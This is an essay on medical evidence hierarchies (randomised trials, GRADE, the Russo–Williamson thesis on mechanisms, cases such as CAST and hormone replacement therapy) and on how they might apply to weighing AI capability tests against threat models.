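# Evidence hierarchies from medicine and the assessment of AI risk

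## What is an evidence hierarchy, and why does medicine put trials at the top?

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of study by how much they should be trusted to support a claim, usually the claim that a medical treatment works. Evidence-based medicine (EBM), a movement that took its name in the early 1990s, brought these rankings into everyday use among doctors, guideline writers and health agencies. Almost every ranking places the randomised controlled trial (RCT), a study in which investigators assign the treatment at random and then compare outcomes, at or near the top. Expert opinion and mechanistic reasoning, which means predicting a treatment's effects from an understanding of how the body works, are near the bottom.

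Philosophers of medicine have disputed this order, and their dispute bears on how to weigh two kinds of evidence about AI hazards, capability tests and threat models, which often support different conclusions. A capability test checks whether an AI system can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system could lead to a specified harm. A system may fail every capability test its developers set while a careful threat model still describes a route to disaster, or it may do alarmingly well on the tests when nobody can explain how harm would follow. If the hazard has never occurred, no record of past cases can settle the conflict.

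Medicine trusts trials over mechanistic reasoning for reasons that may or may not hold outside medicine, and some of them are weaker than many doctors suppose. In the assessment of AI risk, a capability test resembles a trial, since somebody runs an experiment and records the result, and a threat model resembles mechanistic reasoning. Applying medicine's ranking to AI would therefore favor capability tests over threat models.

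### The 1992 manifesto

The movement's founding statement is *Evidence-Based Medicine* (1992), by a working group of clinicians, most of them at McMaster University in Ontario, with Gordon Guyatt as chair. It opens with a junior doctor who admits a 43-year-old man after his first epileptic seizure. In the old style, she asks a senior colleague, who tells her that the risk of another seizure is high, and she passes this on to the worried patient. In the new style, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a computer search at the library, which turns up 25 articles, and picks the one that answers her question. She learns that the risk of recurrence is between 43% and 51% in the first year and between 51% and 60% within three years, but probably under 20% once the patient has gone 18 months without a seizure.

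Guyatt's group presented the contrast as a change of paradigm. In the group's account, doctors of the old school considered unsystematic clinical experience a valid guide to what works, and an understanding of disease mechanisms a sufficient one. Doctors of the new school still used both but gave them less weight. The group called the study of mechanisms "necessary but insufficient", because predictions from basic physiology about how a treatment will affect patients may be wrong.

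In 1992 the group was already correcting the idea that EBM has no use for mechanisms. It pointed out that good studies are scarce, so doctors must often rely on physiology. They also need physiology to judge whether a trial's result applies to a patient who is older or sicker than the people in the trial. The group acknowledged that no one was likely to run a long-term randomised trial of doctors with and without EBM training. The case for EBM therefore rested on a few weaker studies and on the mechanistic argument that doctors who can read research critically will probably treat people better. The group found this argument compelling but added that "compelling rationale has often proved misleading".

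### The rungs of the ladder

The hierarchies that followed use a handful of study types. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a stated method, and a meta-analysis pools their numbers into a single estimate. A cohort study follows people who had a treatment and people who did not, but the researchers don't decide who gets it. A case-control study takes people who did and did not suffer an outcome and finds out which of them had earlier received the treatment. A case series describes treated patients with no comparison group. In an n-of-1 trial, a single patient switches between treatments over time.

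Two British hierarchies show how these fit together. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for the health service, used the first for treatments in 2006, and *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) reproduces it. The second comes from *Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011). It has separate rows for diagnosis, prognosis, harms and screening, and the column below gives its row on whether a treatment helps.

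| Level | NICE, 2006 | Oxford, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meta-analyses and systematic reviews of RCTs; single RCTs | Systematic reviews of RCTs; randomised n-of-1 trials |
| 2 | Cohort and case-control studies, and systematic reviews of them | Single RCTs; observational studies with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | Case reports and case series | Cohort or follow-up studies with a non-randomised comparison group |
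| 4 | Expert opinion and formal consensus | Case series, case-control studies, comparisons with past patients |
| 5 | (no such level) | Mechanism-based reasoning |

NICE split its first two levels by risk of bias, and warned against basing a recommendation on studies with the highest risk. Its hierarchy for treatments has no level for mechanisms. Its hierarchy for diagnostic tests puts physiology, laboratory research and "first principles" on the lowest level, alongside expert opinion. Oxford's hierarchy for treatments, by contrast, puts mechanism-based reasoning alone on the lowest level and leaves out expert opinion. Omitting expert opinion is unusual, since all the older schemes that *History of the concept of levels of evidence* compares put systematic reviews first and expert opinion last.

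The Oxford centre intended its levels as a guide to where the best evidence probably lies, and its introduction to them explicitly denies that they give a definitive judgement of quality (CEBM, 2011). It asks the reader to imagine having five boxes of evidence and a few minutes to make a decision, and to choose which box to open first. A search for studies of the drug warfarin in atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of heart rhythm, returned 2,175 articles, of which seven were RCTs. A doctor short of time would do well to start with those seven. But an observational study with a dramatic effect can be stronger evidence than a systematic review of a few inconclusive trials. In a companion document, CEBM (2011) also concedes that users of any hierarchy are tempted to stop using their judgement.

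### From ranking to grading

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used attempt to build that judgement into the procedure. According to NICE's *Reviewing the evidence*, the institute began using GRADE in its clinical guidelines in 2009. GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence about one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. The strength of any recommendation is judged separately and also depends on harms, costs and what patients value.

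*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the current, simplified version of GRADE. Evidence from RCTs starts with a rating of high. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because the treated and untreated groups may differ in ways that no statistical adjustment removes. The older version that Clarke and colleagues reprint has a third starting point, "very low", for all other evidence, including evidence of mechanism.

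Raters then consider five reasons to lower the grade:

- **Risk of bias.** The studies have flaws of design or execution, for instance because the doctors knew which patients were getting the drug.
- **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree with one another.
- **Indirectness.** The patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies are not the ones in question.
- **Imprecision.** There are too few data to pin the effect down.
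- **Publication bias.** Studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed in the drawer.

Evidence from non-randomised studies can also move up. Raters consider raising it one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk of the outcome, and two levels if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. They do this because a hidden difference between the groups could easily produce a small effect but would rarely produce a huge one. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough for one level.

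Evidence can also move up if it shows a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. Such a gradient can mislead, as when several case-control studies found that people who drank more coffee had pancreatic cancer more often. Smoking caused this pattern, because heavier smokers drank more coffee. Under the older version of GRADE, evidence could also move up when every plausible distortion would have made the effect look smaller than it was.

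The 2025 guidance makes one exception that departs entirely from the usual order, for harms that almost never happen to people who have not had the procedure. In records of more than 97,000 outpatient colonoscopies, 0.85 patients per thousand had a perforated bowel within 30 days. A comparison group would show how often this would have happened anyway, but hardly anybody's bowel perforates spontaneously in a given month. Guyatt and colleagues therefore count such a study as high-certainty evidence even without a comparison group.

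### Confounding, and what chance does about it

The main argument for trials is that, for most treatments, something other than the treatment could explain why patients recovered. Worrall (2007), in *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses the example of vitamin C for colds. Suppose a doctor gives vitamin C to a group of patients with colds and all of them recover within a week. They might have recovered anyway, so the doctor adds a second group who get no vitamin C, and they recover more slowly. But the second group may have been older or had worse colds, a problem known as confounding. The doctor can match the groups for age, severity and everything else that seems relevant, but a difference nobody has thought of may still explain the result.

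Clarke and colleagues put it in terms of probability. Let *A* be the treatment, *B* recovery, and *C* the known causes of recovery. A study estimates how probable recovery is with and without the treatment when the known causes are held fixed, and looks for

P(*B* | *A*, *C*) ≠ P(*B* | not-*A*, *C*).

If the two differ, treatment and recovery are correlated in the relevant sense. But an unknown cause of recovery, *C*′, may also be correlated with *A*. For example, doctors might give the treatment mostly to patients who look strong, or health-conscious people might ask for it. The difference would then disappear if *C*′ were also held fixed, but researchers can't hold fixed a factor they haven't identified.

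Randomisation targets the link between *A* and *C*′. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, nothing about the patient influences the decision, so an unknown cause can be correlated with the treatment only by chance. Large chance imbalances become less likely as the trial grows. If 20 patients, ten of whom carry an unknown trait that speeds recovery, are divided at random into two groups of ten, one group will have seven or more of the carriers about 18% of the time. That imbalance could easily be mistaken for an effect of treatment. With 2,000 patients and 1,000 carriers, a split as uneven as 70% to 30% practically never happens.

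Randomisation also stops doctors from choosing which patients get the treatment. A doctor who believes in a new drug may unintentionally give it to the patients most likely to do well. Differences can still arise after allocation, through extra attention or a patient's own hopes, so good trials add blinding, which means that neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo.

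R. A. Fisher, who invented the randomised experiment, had a further argument for it, based on probability. In his example, a woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She is given eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 possible arrangements, so if she is guessing, she has a 1 in 70 chance of getting all eight right. Randomising the order therefore lets the experimenter calculate how likely her result would be by luck alone. As Worrall observes, it does not rule out the possibility that a friend is signalling to her from across the room, and someone still has to think of that and exclude it.

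### Two reversals

Trials that overturned practices doctors were confident in probably did more for EBM than any of these arguments. The most famous example involves the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. After a heart attack, the heart often produces extra beats, and patients with these beats are more likely to suffer cardiac arrest. The drugs suppress the beats, so doctors expected them to save lives, and giving them became standard treatment.

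The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) checked this by counting deaths. According to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), after an average of ten months 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial early. The extra beats did predict cardiac arrest, and the drugs did suppress them. The mistake was to treat the heart's rhythm as a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the one that matters, and to assume that improving the rhythm would also reduce deaths.

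The article *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* recounts an analysis by Holman, who considers the drug industry's financial interests and sees the episode as a massive case of sponsorship bias. Holman concludes that CAST does not give sufficient grounds for preferring statistical to mechanistic evidence. The objection has some force. If commercial interests distorted the earlier case for the drugs, then CAST compares a good trial with a corrupted body of evidence, and we can learn less from it about how an honest mechanistic case would have fared. But the objection doesn't change the death count, and nobody would have known about the excess deaths without a comparison group.

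Hormone replacement therapy is the more instructive case, because the trial contradicted statistical studies as well as physiology. Howick (2011) describes the case in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*. In 1987 Petitti, Perlman and Sidney compared the records of 2,656 women who took oestrogen with those of 3,437 who did not, over ten years or more. The women on hormones seemed to die less often from every cause except cancer. Other studies found similar results. There was also a plausible mechanism, since oestrogen was thought to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely, all of which should protect the heart. Doctors prescribed the hormones widely.

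Then in 2002 Rossouw and colleagues reported a large randomised trial in which the women on hormones did worse, with heart disease and stroke among the harms. That one trial was enough to cast doubt on the combined case from correlation and mechanism. It also counts against the idea that agreement between the two is a safeguard, which the Russo–Williamson thesis (that establishing a cause normally takes evidence of both) might suggest.

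Howick admits that it would be circular to cite such reversals as proof that trials are right, since one has to trust the trial to call the episode a correction. In this case, the earlier data contain independent evidence for believing the trial. The women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Nobody thinks oestrogen protects against homicide, so the two groups must have differed in how they lived, and the same differences could account for the hormone users' healthier hearts. Many of the trial's participants were over 60, however, and some researchers still hold that hormones protect women who start between 50 and 59. Howick notes that this is contested, and that the result for women over 60 stands either way.

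### Objections to the top of the ladder

Philosophical criticism of the ranking starts from the fact that much of medicine has never been tested in a trial. Worrall points out that nobody has run an RCT of penicillin for pneumonia or of removing an inflamed appendix, yet nobody doubts that these treatments work. A defender of trials might answer that we lack real evidence in these cases and that only ethics prevents us from getting it. Worrall replies that a trial that left some patients with acute appendicitis untreated would be monstrous precisely because we already have excellent evidence that surgery saves them, and that without such evidence there would be nothing wrong with the trial.

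He then disputes the claim that has persuaded most doctors, that randomising makes the two groups alike in every respect except the treatment. Taken literally, this is false, and trialists know it, since they routinely check for imbalances after the draw. A random draw that can leave the groups unequal in age can also leave them unequal in something no one has thought to check. Defenders usually reply that serious imbalance is improbable. Worrall answers that we can learn little about the single division the investigators made from the average over endless repetitions, and that because the list of possible unknown factors has no end, an imbalance in at least one of them may be quite likely.

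This objection can be partly answered. A trial does not need to balance each factor separately. The combined effect of the unlisted causes, however many there are, shows up in how much outcomes vary among patients who had the same treatment, and statisticians use that variation to calculate how large a difference luck alone would produce. But the calculation allows for bad luck at some stated rate, so some faultless trials will give the wrong answer, and it is impossible to tell which ones from the trials themselves.

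Leonard Leibovici published an example in 2001. He took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, divided them at random into two groups in 2000, and had someone say a short prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers (*p* = 0.04) and shorter hospital stays (*p* = 0.01), even though the prayer came years later. Leibovici did not believe the prayer had worked and did not expect his readers to. He argued that a significant result should hardly change our minds when the hypothesis is absurd to begin with. Howick replies that we can dismiss the study on statistical grounds alone, because it is unclear whether Leibovici had chosen those outcomes in advance, the typical stay differed by only a day, and deaths did not differ significantly. Both responses are reasonable, but neither follows from the study's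 place in an evidence hierarchy, which would be near the top.

Worrall does fully accept one argument for randomisation, that it stops doctors from steering patients into a particular treatment group. But he regards random allocation as one of several ways to take that choice away from clinicians. The argument gives trials a real advantage, but a smaller one than the phrase "gold standard" implies.

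Nancy Cartwright makes a different criticism. She grants that an ideal RCT can establish a causal claim by itself, but says that real "RCTs need a number of demanding assumptions beyond valid reasoning." Clarke and colleagues, who quote her, give the example of patients who can tell which treatment they are getting. The groups then differ in their expectations as well as their treatment, so randomisation no longer isolates the treatment's effect. They think that when a real trial does give strong support, it is because of the expert judgement that went into its design, so the trials at the top of the hierarchy also depend on the judgement it puts at the bottom.

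The philosopher Jacob Stegenga is among the critics of meta-analysis, which most hierarchies rank above even single trials. Pooling many small trials is meant to come close to running one large one, but the trials usually differ in which patients were admitted and how the treatment was given, and Worrall finds the reasons behind the rules for combining them unclear. Pooling also cannot correct a biased supply of studies. Guyatt and colleagues cite a comparison of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals published. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable; 22 of these were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A meta-analysis of the published papers would therefore have given a precise but wrong estimate of how well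 the drugs worked.

EBM's defenders reply that these criticisms apply to an older version of EBM. They are partly right, though Worrall does quote a standard EBM textbook that advised readers who found that a study was not randomised to stop and go on to the next article. By 1996 the movement's leaders were writing that EBM is not restricted to randomised trials, and that some treatments, such as successful ones for otherwise fatal conditions, do not need them. GRADE also does not rank evidence by study type alone. It lowers the rating of trials that are biased, small or selectively published, which addresses the antidepressant example, and raises the rating of observational studies with very large effects, which partly addresses the appendix example.

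The reply works well for statistical studies and less well for the lowest levels of the hierarchy. Reviewers can upgrade evidence based on the size and pattern of effects in groups of patients, but they have no comparable grounds for upgrading evidence of a mechanism, even one that laboratory work has thoroughly established. In practice, according to Clarke and colleagues, reviewers who have statistical studies usually ignore evidence of mechanism. Medicine also has no agreed way to combine different kinds of evidence when they conflict, a problem that, as Worrall points out, the more flexible position raises and the rigid one avoided.

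### The corresponding terms in AI

Evidence about AI systems comes in a few standard forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems on, for instance, school mathematics or repairing faulty software. A capability test, also called a dangerous capability evaluation, is narrower and checks for a particular ability that could do harm, such as breaking into a computer network without help. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave in any way they can, which produces a collection of failures rather than a score. A threat model, which can be written without running the system, describes who or what would cause the harm, what they would need from the system, and which steps lie between the system's output and the damage.

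## Must a causal claim rest on a mechanism as well as a correlation?

Under medicine's evidence hierarchies, a good enough statistical study can show that a treatment works even if no one can explain how. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued instead that anyone who claims a drug causes recovery is committed to both a correlation between the two and a process that connects them, and normally has to establish both. If they are right, evidence of mechanism should rank alongside trial results, well above where the hierarchies put it.

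### What the thesis requires

The Russo–Williamson thesis, as stated by Clarke and colleagues (who include Russo and Williamson), is that medical researchers must normally show two things to establish that *A* causes *B*. One is that *A* and *B* are suitably correlated, typically even after allowing for *B*'s other known causes. The other is that "some underlying mechanism linking A and B" exists and can account for the difference *A* makes to *B*.

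In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) explains what he means by "mechanism", "establish" and "normally", and much of the later argument depends on how these words are read. A mechanism can be an organised system, such as the heart pumping blood, or a single process, such as a pacemaker's signal travelling down a wire. One needs to establish only that a suitable mechanism exists, even if its details remain unknown.

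Researchers have established a causal claim when they are entitled to treat the claim itself as evidence for further conclusions. This is a high standard, because they must be confident both that the claim is true and that new findings will not overturn it. They can still be wrong. Williamson thinks it makes sense to say that researchers had established stress as the main cause of stomach ulcers and that later work showed it was not. He also distinguishes establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution. Doctors may be right to use a treatment before anyone has established that it works if it has few drawbacks or if going without it could do great harm.

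The word "normally" allows for exceptions. Sometimes a cause makes no difference to the probability of its effect, because something else would have produced the effect anyway. A cause can also be an absence, as when failure to treat a patient leads to a blood clot. No physical process can start from something that did not happen, so there is no ordinary mechanism to find.

The thesis asks for evidence of two things, a correlation and a mechanism, and a single well-run trial could in principle supply both. It doesn't require two kinds of study, such as a trial on patients plus laboratory experiments. Gillies's rough version in *Causality in Medicine and the Streptomycin Case* seems to require both kinds, because it says researchers must combine statistics about groups of people with evidence of mechanism that usually comes from laboratory work. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, removed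 the ambiguity by distinguishing the type of evidence from its object, meaning what it is evidence of, and Clarke and colleagues adopt her distinction.

Williamson explains how this could happen by a process of elimination. Suppose there are many large, well-conducted, independent trials, and most find a sizeable effect in the same direction. Chance, bias and confounding are then poor explanations of the result. If nothing else we know counts against a mechanism, either *A* causes *B* or *B* causes *A*, and the order of events can usually rule out the second. Some mechanism must therefore link the two, even though we can't tell from the trials how it works. Williamson thinks these conditions are very rarely met. He looked for examples among the evaluations of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, and offers only one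 possible case, mists from strong inorganic acids.

### Arguments for requiring both

The simplest argument for the thesis is that correlations have many explanations besides causation. Williamson lists twelve ways *A* and *B* could be correlated without *A* causing *B*. Clarke and colleagues mention that bread prices in Britain are correlated with sea levels in Venice, but only because both have been rising for largely unrelated reasons. Cases of phthisis, consumption and scrofula used to be correlated because all three are names for tuberculosis. A thermometer's reading goes up with the temperature, and we know which causes which because we know how thermometers work.

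This kind of reasoning affects real decisions, such as IARC's assessment of mobile phones. The largest study showed a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and another large study, from Sweden, had similar results, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak. According to Williamson, the agency therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and treated the causal claim as neither established nor ruled out.

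The argument has more force against observational studies than against trials. When investigators assign a treatment at random, neither the outcome nor a background trend can have caused the assignment. Trials can still mislead through chance, bias after allocation, or measuring so many outcomes that a few differ by luck, but better trials can reduce these problems. Wilde (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* that the argument shows a correlation is not enough, but gives little reason to think the missing element must be an established mechanism.

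Russo and Williamson's second argument starts from how doctors use causal claims. Doctors use them to predict and to intervene, which requires a correlation, because a treatment that makes no difference to recovery is useless. Doctors also use them to explain, and Russo and Williamson hold that explaining a patient's lung cancer by smoking means pointing to the process through which smoke produced the tumour. If so, a causal claim implies that a mechanism exists, and someone who has established the claim must have established the mechanism too.

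Russo and Williamson also appeal to history. In Vienna in the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis compared two maternity wards and concluded that medical students, who worked in only one of them, were spreading childbed fever with their dirty hands. Many doctors rejected this until germ theory explained it decades later. Russo and Williamson say that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's studies linking smoking to lung cancer were not fully accepted until researchers had found the mechanism. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for proposing that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes stomach ulcers, and again a mechanism changed people's minds.

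Clarke and colleagues add two cases in which evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism came in opposite orders. In 1892 cholera struck Hamburg but hardly touched Altona, a town downstream that received Hamburg's sewage. Altona filtered its water through sand and Hamburg did not. The comparison strongly suggested that filtering prevented cholera, but it did not convince everyone. Robert Koch, who had identified the cholera bacterium eight years earlier, proposed that the sand removed it, and bacterial counts before and after filtering confirmed this. His view then became generally accepted.

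With anthrax, the mechanism came before the trial. Casimir Davaine blamed a microbe in 1863, and over the following years Koch and Louis Pasteur worked out how it survived in soil and explained away apparent counterexamples. Full acceptance came only in 1881, when Pasteur divided 50 sheep at random into two groups of 25, vaccinated one group and injected all 50 with anthrax. All the unvaccinated sheep died of anthrax, and one vaccinated sheep died of complications of pregnancy.

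A more extreme case is Leibovici's trial, in which patients seemed to benefit from a prayer said years after they left hospital. Williamson argues that EBM cannot justify the obvious conclusion that the prayer did nothing, because it ranks considerations about mechanisms below any randomised trial. The thesis does justify that conclusion, since current science does not allow for a mechanism that works backwards in time.

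One could also reach this conclusion by giving the hypothesis a very low probability before looking at the data. Williamson thinks that approach can be criticised as subjective. But deciding that science has no place for a mechanism is also a judgement about what is plausible, and neither judgement is obviously more objective than the other.

### The cost of waiting for a mechanism

Howick draws the opposite lesson from the same histories. If doctors had adopted Semmelweis's precautions when his figures became available, they would have saved many mothers and babies. If governments had restricted smoking before anyone knew how smoke causes tumours, life expectancy in many countries would have risen decades earlier.

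Williamson's distinction between establishing a claim and acting on it only partly answers this objection. Disinfecting hands is cheap, so the hospital could have ordered it as a precaution while its doctors went on arguing about the cause. But Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, asks whether Russo and Williamson are describing how scientists behave or prescribing how they ought to behave. If they are only describing, then perhaps Semmelweis's colleagues were wrong to insist on a mechanism. If they are prescribing, Broadbent sees the startling consequence that, had germ theory never come along, we would still be right to dismiss Semmelweis's claim today, however much evidence had accumulated that disinfecting hands works.

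Broadbent considers finding mechanisms a good goal for research but a bad method for deciding what causes what. People in Turkey have known for centuries that adding water makes the spirit raki go cloudy, and it would be absurd to say that they didn't know this until a chemist explained it. Williamson could agree about the raki, because on his reading the thesis requires only that some mechanism exists, and centuries of seeing raki go cloudy are good evidence that one does.

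Semmelweis's figures and the prayer trial seem to call for opposite rules. The natural way to reconcile them is to distinguish a lack of evidence for a mechanism from evidence that there is none. Nobody in the 1840s knew how dirty hands could cause a fever, whereas well-confirmed science gives us strong reason to think that a prayer cannot change the past. This distinction is easier to draw in hindsight. Many of Semmelweis's contemporaries believed that bad air spread disease, so they too thought they knew how disease worked, and their theory offered no obvious way for hands to spread it.

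Howick also lists treatments that doctors accepted without knowing a mechanism. People used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain. When Howick wrote in 2011, researchers still did not properly understand general anaesthesia, or how electrodes implanted in the brain suppress the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Williamson doubts that comparative studies alone established any of these treatments, since aspirin and anaesthesia were in use long before systematic trials. But he accepts that clinical studies can sometimes be enough, and says the thesis allows for this because they can also show that a mechanism exists.

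Howick uses goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, to show that a mechanism can be enough without a trial. A large goitre can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Good evidence already showed that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and by simple mechanics, a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found, as expected, that patients breathed better. Howick questions whether the trial was ethical.

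The example is persuasive but supports less than Howick claims. Clinical studies had already shown that the treatment shrinks goitres and rarely does serious harm. Reasoning about mechanisms supplied only the last step, from a smaller swelling to easier breathing, and that inference was about as secure as any in medicine. The example shows that researchers need not run a trial of the whole chain if they have tested the doubtful links, but not that they could have done without trials altogether.

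Howick also objects that having both kinds of evidence does not guarantee a correct answer. Besides hormone replacement therapy, he cites bloodletting, which had a theory behind it and patients who recovered after being bled. He concludes that the quality of the evidence matters more than having both kinds. These cases do not refute the thesis, which is that establishing a cause requires both kinds of evidence, not that having both guarantees the right conclusion.

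### Are the two sides arguing about the same thing?

Williamson replied to Howick's argument that they might be "talking at cross-purposes", in an exchange Howick printed. Howick is discussing mechanistic reasoning, which means using known mechanisms to predict what will happen to patients, while Williamson is discussing evidence that a linking mechanism exists, which a trial could provide. A treatment like aspirin therefore counts against requiring mechanistic reasoning but not against the Russo–Williamson thesis.

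Howick was not satisfied, for three reasons. He could not see how evidence for a mechanism helps to establish that a treatment works unless one can reason from the mechanism to the effect. He also could not see how a trial could provide evidence of a mechanism without circularity, since the only way seemed to be to observe an effect and assume that some mechanism produced it. Finally, he thought Williamson had undermined his own position by asking for a mechanism as well as evidence that the cause makes a difference, because evidence that a treatment makes a difference is already evidence that it works.

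The last of these objections is mostly about words. A treatment can "make a difference" in the statistical sense, meaning that outcomes differ between the groups after researchers allow for the known causes, even if the explanation is something they overlooked. The charge of circularity is more serious. Williamson's process of elimination, published eight years later, partly answers it, because it infers the mechanism by ruling out the alternatives one at a time. But once a set of trials has ruled out every other explanation, it has already shown that the treatment works. The mechanism follows from that conclusion and adds no support to it, so in these cases the thesis is true but gives researchers nothing extra to do.

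Williamson anticipates the objection that his reading makes the thesis trivial. He replies that the thesis still conflicts with EBM where trials are missing or weak. His example is the treatment of newborn babies whose immature lungs cannot put enough oxygen into the blood. In ECMO, a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Observational studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood exactly how the machine worked. Williamson thinks this was enough to establish that ECMO saved lives. It was not enough under EBM's standards, so researchers ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. The thesis has practical consequences here because a well-understood mechanism can make up for the lack of a trial by making it credible that a large observed difference is real.

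### Weaker versions

Illari concluded that whether the thesis is true depends on how one reads it. Besides distinguishing type from object, she separated versions of the thesis by which mechanisms they require evidence of and how much evidence they require. She thought two of the weaker versions were worth defending, but not the stronger ones. Later writers have mostly argued about how much evidence is enough.

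Wilde uses the case of smoking to argue that defenders of the strong thesis face a dilemma. By 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians had considered whether a common cause, such as an inherited disposition, might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. It concluded that smoking itself was a cause, and suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. The biological details were still uncertain in 1976, but Wilde thinks it implausible that nobody had established the causal link before then. If he is right, the strong thesis is false, at least on the natural reading, because researchers established a cause without first establishing a mechanism.

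Gillies responds to the smoking case by weakening the thesis. According to Wilde, his version requires researchers to establish the correlation but only to make the mechanism plausible. He counts a mechanism as plausible when general background knowledge supports it, even if nobody has tested it directly. Smoking meets this standard because scientists knew by 1976 that some chemicals can start tumours, that cigarette smoke contains a great many chemicals, and that some of these probably reach the lungs.

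Wilde thinks the weak version has a different problem. Defenders of the thesis believe that causal claims explain by pointing to mechanisms, so "smoking causes lung cancer" implies that a mechanism exists. They also accept that establishing a claim establishes what it implies. It follows that no one can establish that smoking causes lung cancer while the mechanism remains merely plausible. Gillies thinks someone can, so he would have to abandon the account of explanation that motivated the thesis.

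Wilde's solution is to distinguish what researchers need before they establish a causal claim from what they have afterwards. Beforehand, they need an established correlation and a plausible mechanism. Once they have established the claim, they have also established that a mechanism exists, because the claim implies it. Wilde borrows this distinction from a debate about knowledge. Someone can come to know that all emeralds are green by examining only some of them, and can then rely on that knowledge when judging other questions.

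Wilde's solution implies that establishing a claim creates evidence that was not there before, which may look suspicious. Wilde replies that established theories often go beyond the evidence that supported them, but does not present the solution as conclusive. The solution probably describes good practice better than the strong thesis does, but it is less certain that the smoking case refutes that thesis. Wilde relies partly on the measures the doctors of 1962 proposed to infer that they had established the link, yet a mere suspicion might justify a measure as inexpensive as an education campaign. Wilde considers this objection and answers that misplaced advice wastes money and damages public trust.

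Others give up the demand for both. Howick's examples suggest that researchers need only one of the two kinds of evidence, provided it is good enough. A defender of this view can still give mechanisms an important role by distinguishing between establishing a cause and understanding it. A correlation may be enough to predict what a treatment will do, but explaining the result requires a mechanism. Olaf Dammann's *Etiological Explanations* draws a similar line between public health and clinical medicine. Persuading people to smoke less reduces lung disease even if nobody refers to a mechanism, but someone designing a drug to interrupt a disease needs to know how the disease develops.

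The either-suffices view fits the history of medicine well, including aspirin and, with the reservation above, goitre. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on what counts as "good enough". A correlation suffices by itself only if researchers have already ruled out the rival explanations, and they need some knowledge of how things work to know which rivals to consider.

### Appraising mechanisms in practice

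Supporters of the thesis have developed it into a programme called EBM+, which asks reviewers to appraise evidence of mechanisms as explicitly as they appraise trials. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, admit that mechanistic reasoning has done great harm. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, fearing that babies on their backs might choke on vomit, and this advice led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. But Parkkinen and colleagues blame a failure to properly check the evidence for choking, which amounted to little more than a convincing story. Similarly, they argue that there was never much reason to assume that the heart drugs in the CAST trial would prevent deaths by suppressing extra beats.

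This defence relies on hindsight, and a review panel in the 1980s might well have found both arguments convincing. Still, evidence of mechanisms has sometimes solved problems that outcome data had not. Around 5% of patients who took the HIV drug abacavir had a severe and sometimes life-threatening reaction, and doctors could not predict who was at risk. Researchers noticed similarities with the mechanisms behind other drug reactions, which led them to a genetic variant that the affected patients shared. Doctors now screen for the variant, and the reaction has become much less common.

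In *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+* (2021), Williamson considers whether anyone could carry out such appraisals routinely, given how varied studies of mechanisms are. He answers that IARC already does something very similar. At a meeting in March 2018 on styrene and two other chemicals, separate groups spent four days assessing studies of exposure, humans, animals and mechanisms, then about three days combining their conclusions. The mechanisms group was the largest, with 15 members. The agency has completed more than a thousand evaluations, and evidence of mechanisms can change its verdict. In 2002 it found the evidence insufficient to establish that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. Ten years later the human studies were still limited, but the agency considered the claim established because the evidence of a mechanism had become strong.

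More judgement could also leave more room for bias, since reviewers might exaggerate a mechanism that suits them. Williamson replies that trials and mechanistic studies tend to have different flaws, and that different groups with different interests often carry them out, so each provides a check on the other. IARC also excludes people with financial conflicts and does not let scientists evaluate their own work. These precautions are sensible, but Williamson offers only anecdotal evidence that the agency's judgements about mechanisms are consistent.

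EBM+ treats a causal claim as only as secure as the weaker of two supporting claims, one about correlation and one about mechanism. The same study may count towards both.

### What the thesis would ask of a claim about AI

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, but their positions can be applied to the claim that releasing a particular AI system raises the risk of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone starts with its help. The correlation would be a difference in the probability of such a pandemic with and without the system, other causes being equal. The mechanism would be a route from the system's output to the pandemic, which is what a threat model is meant to describe.

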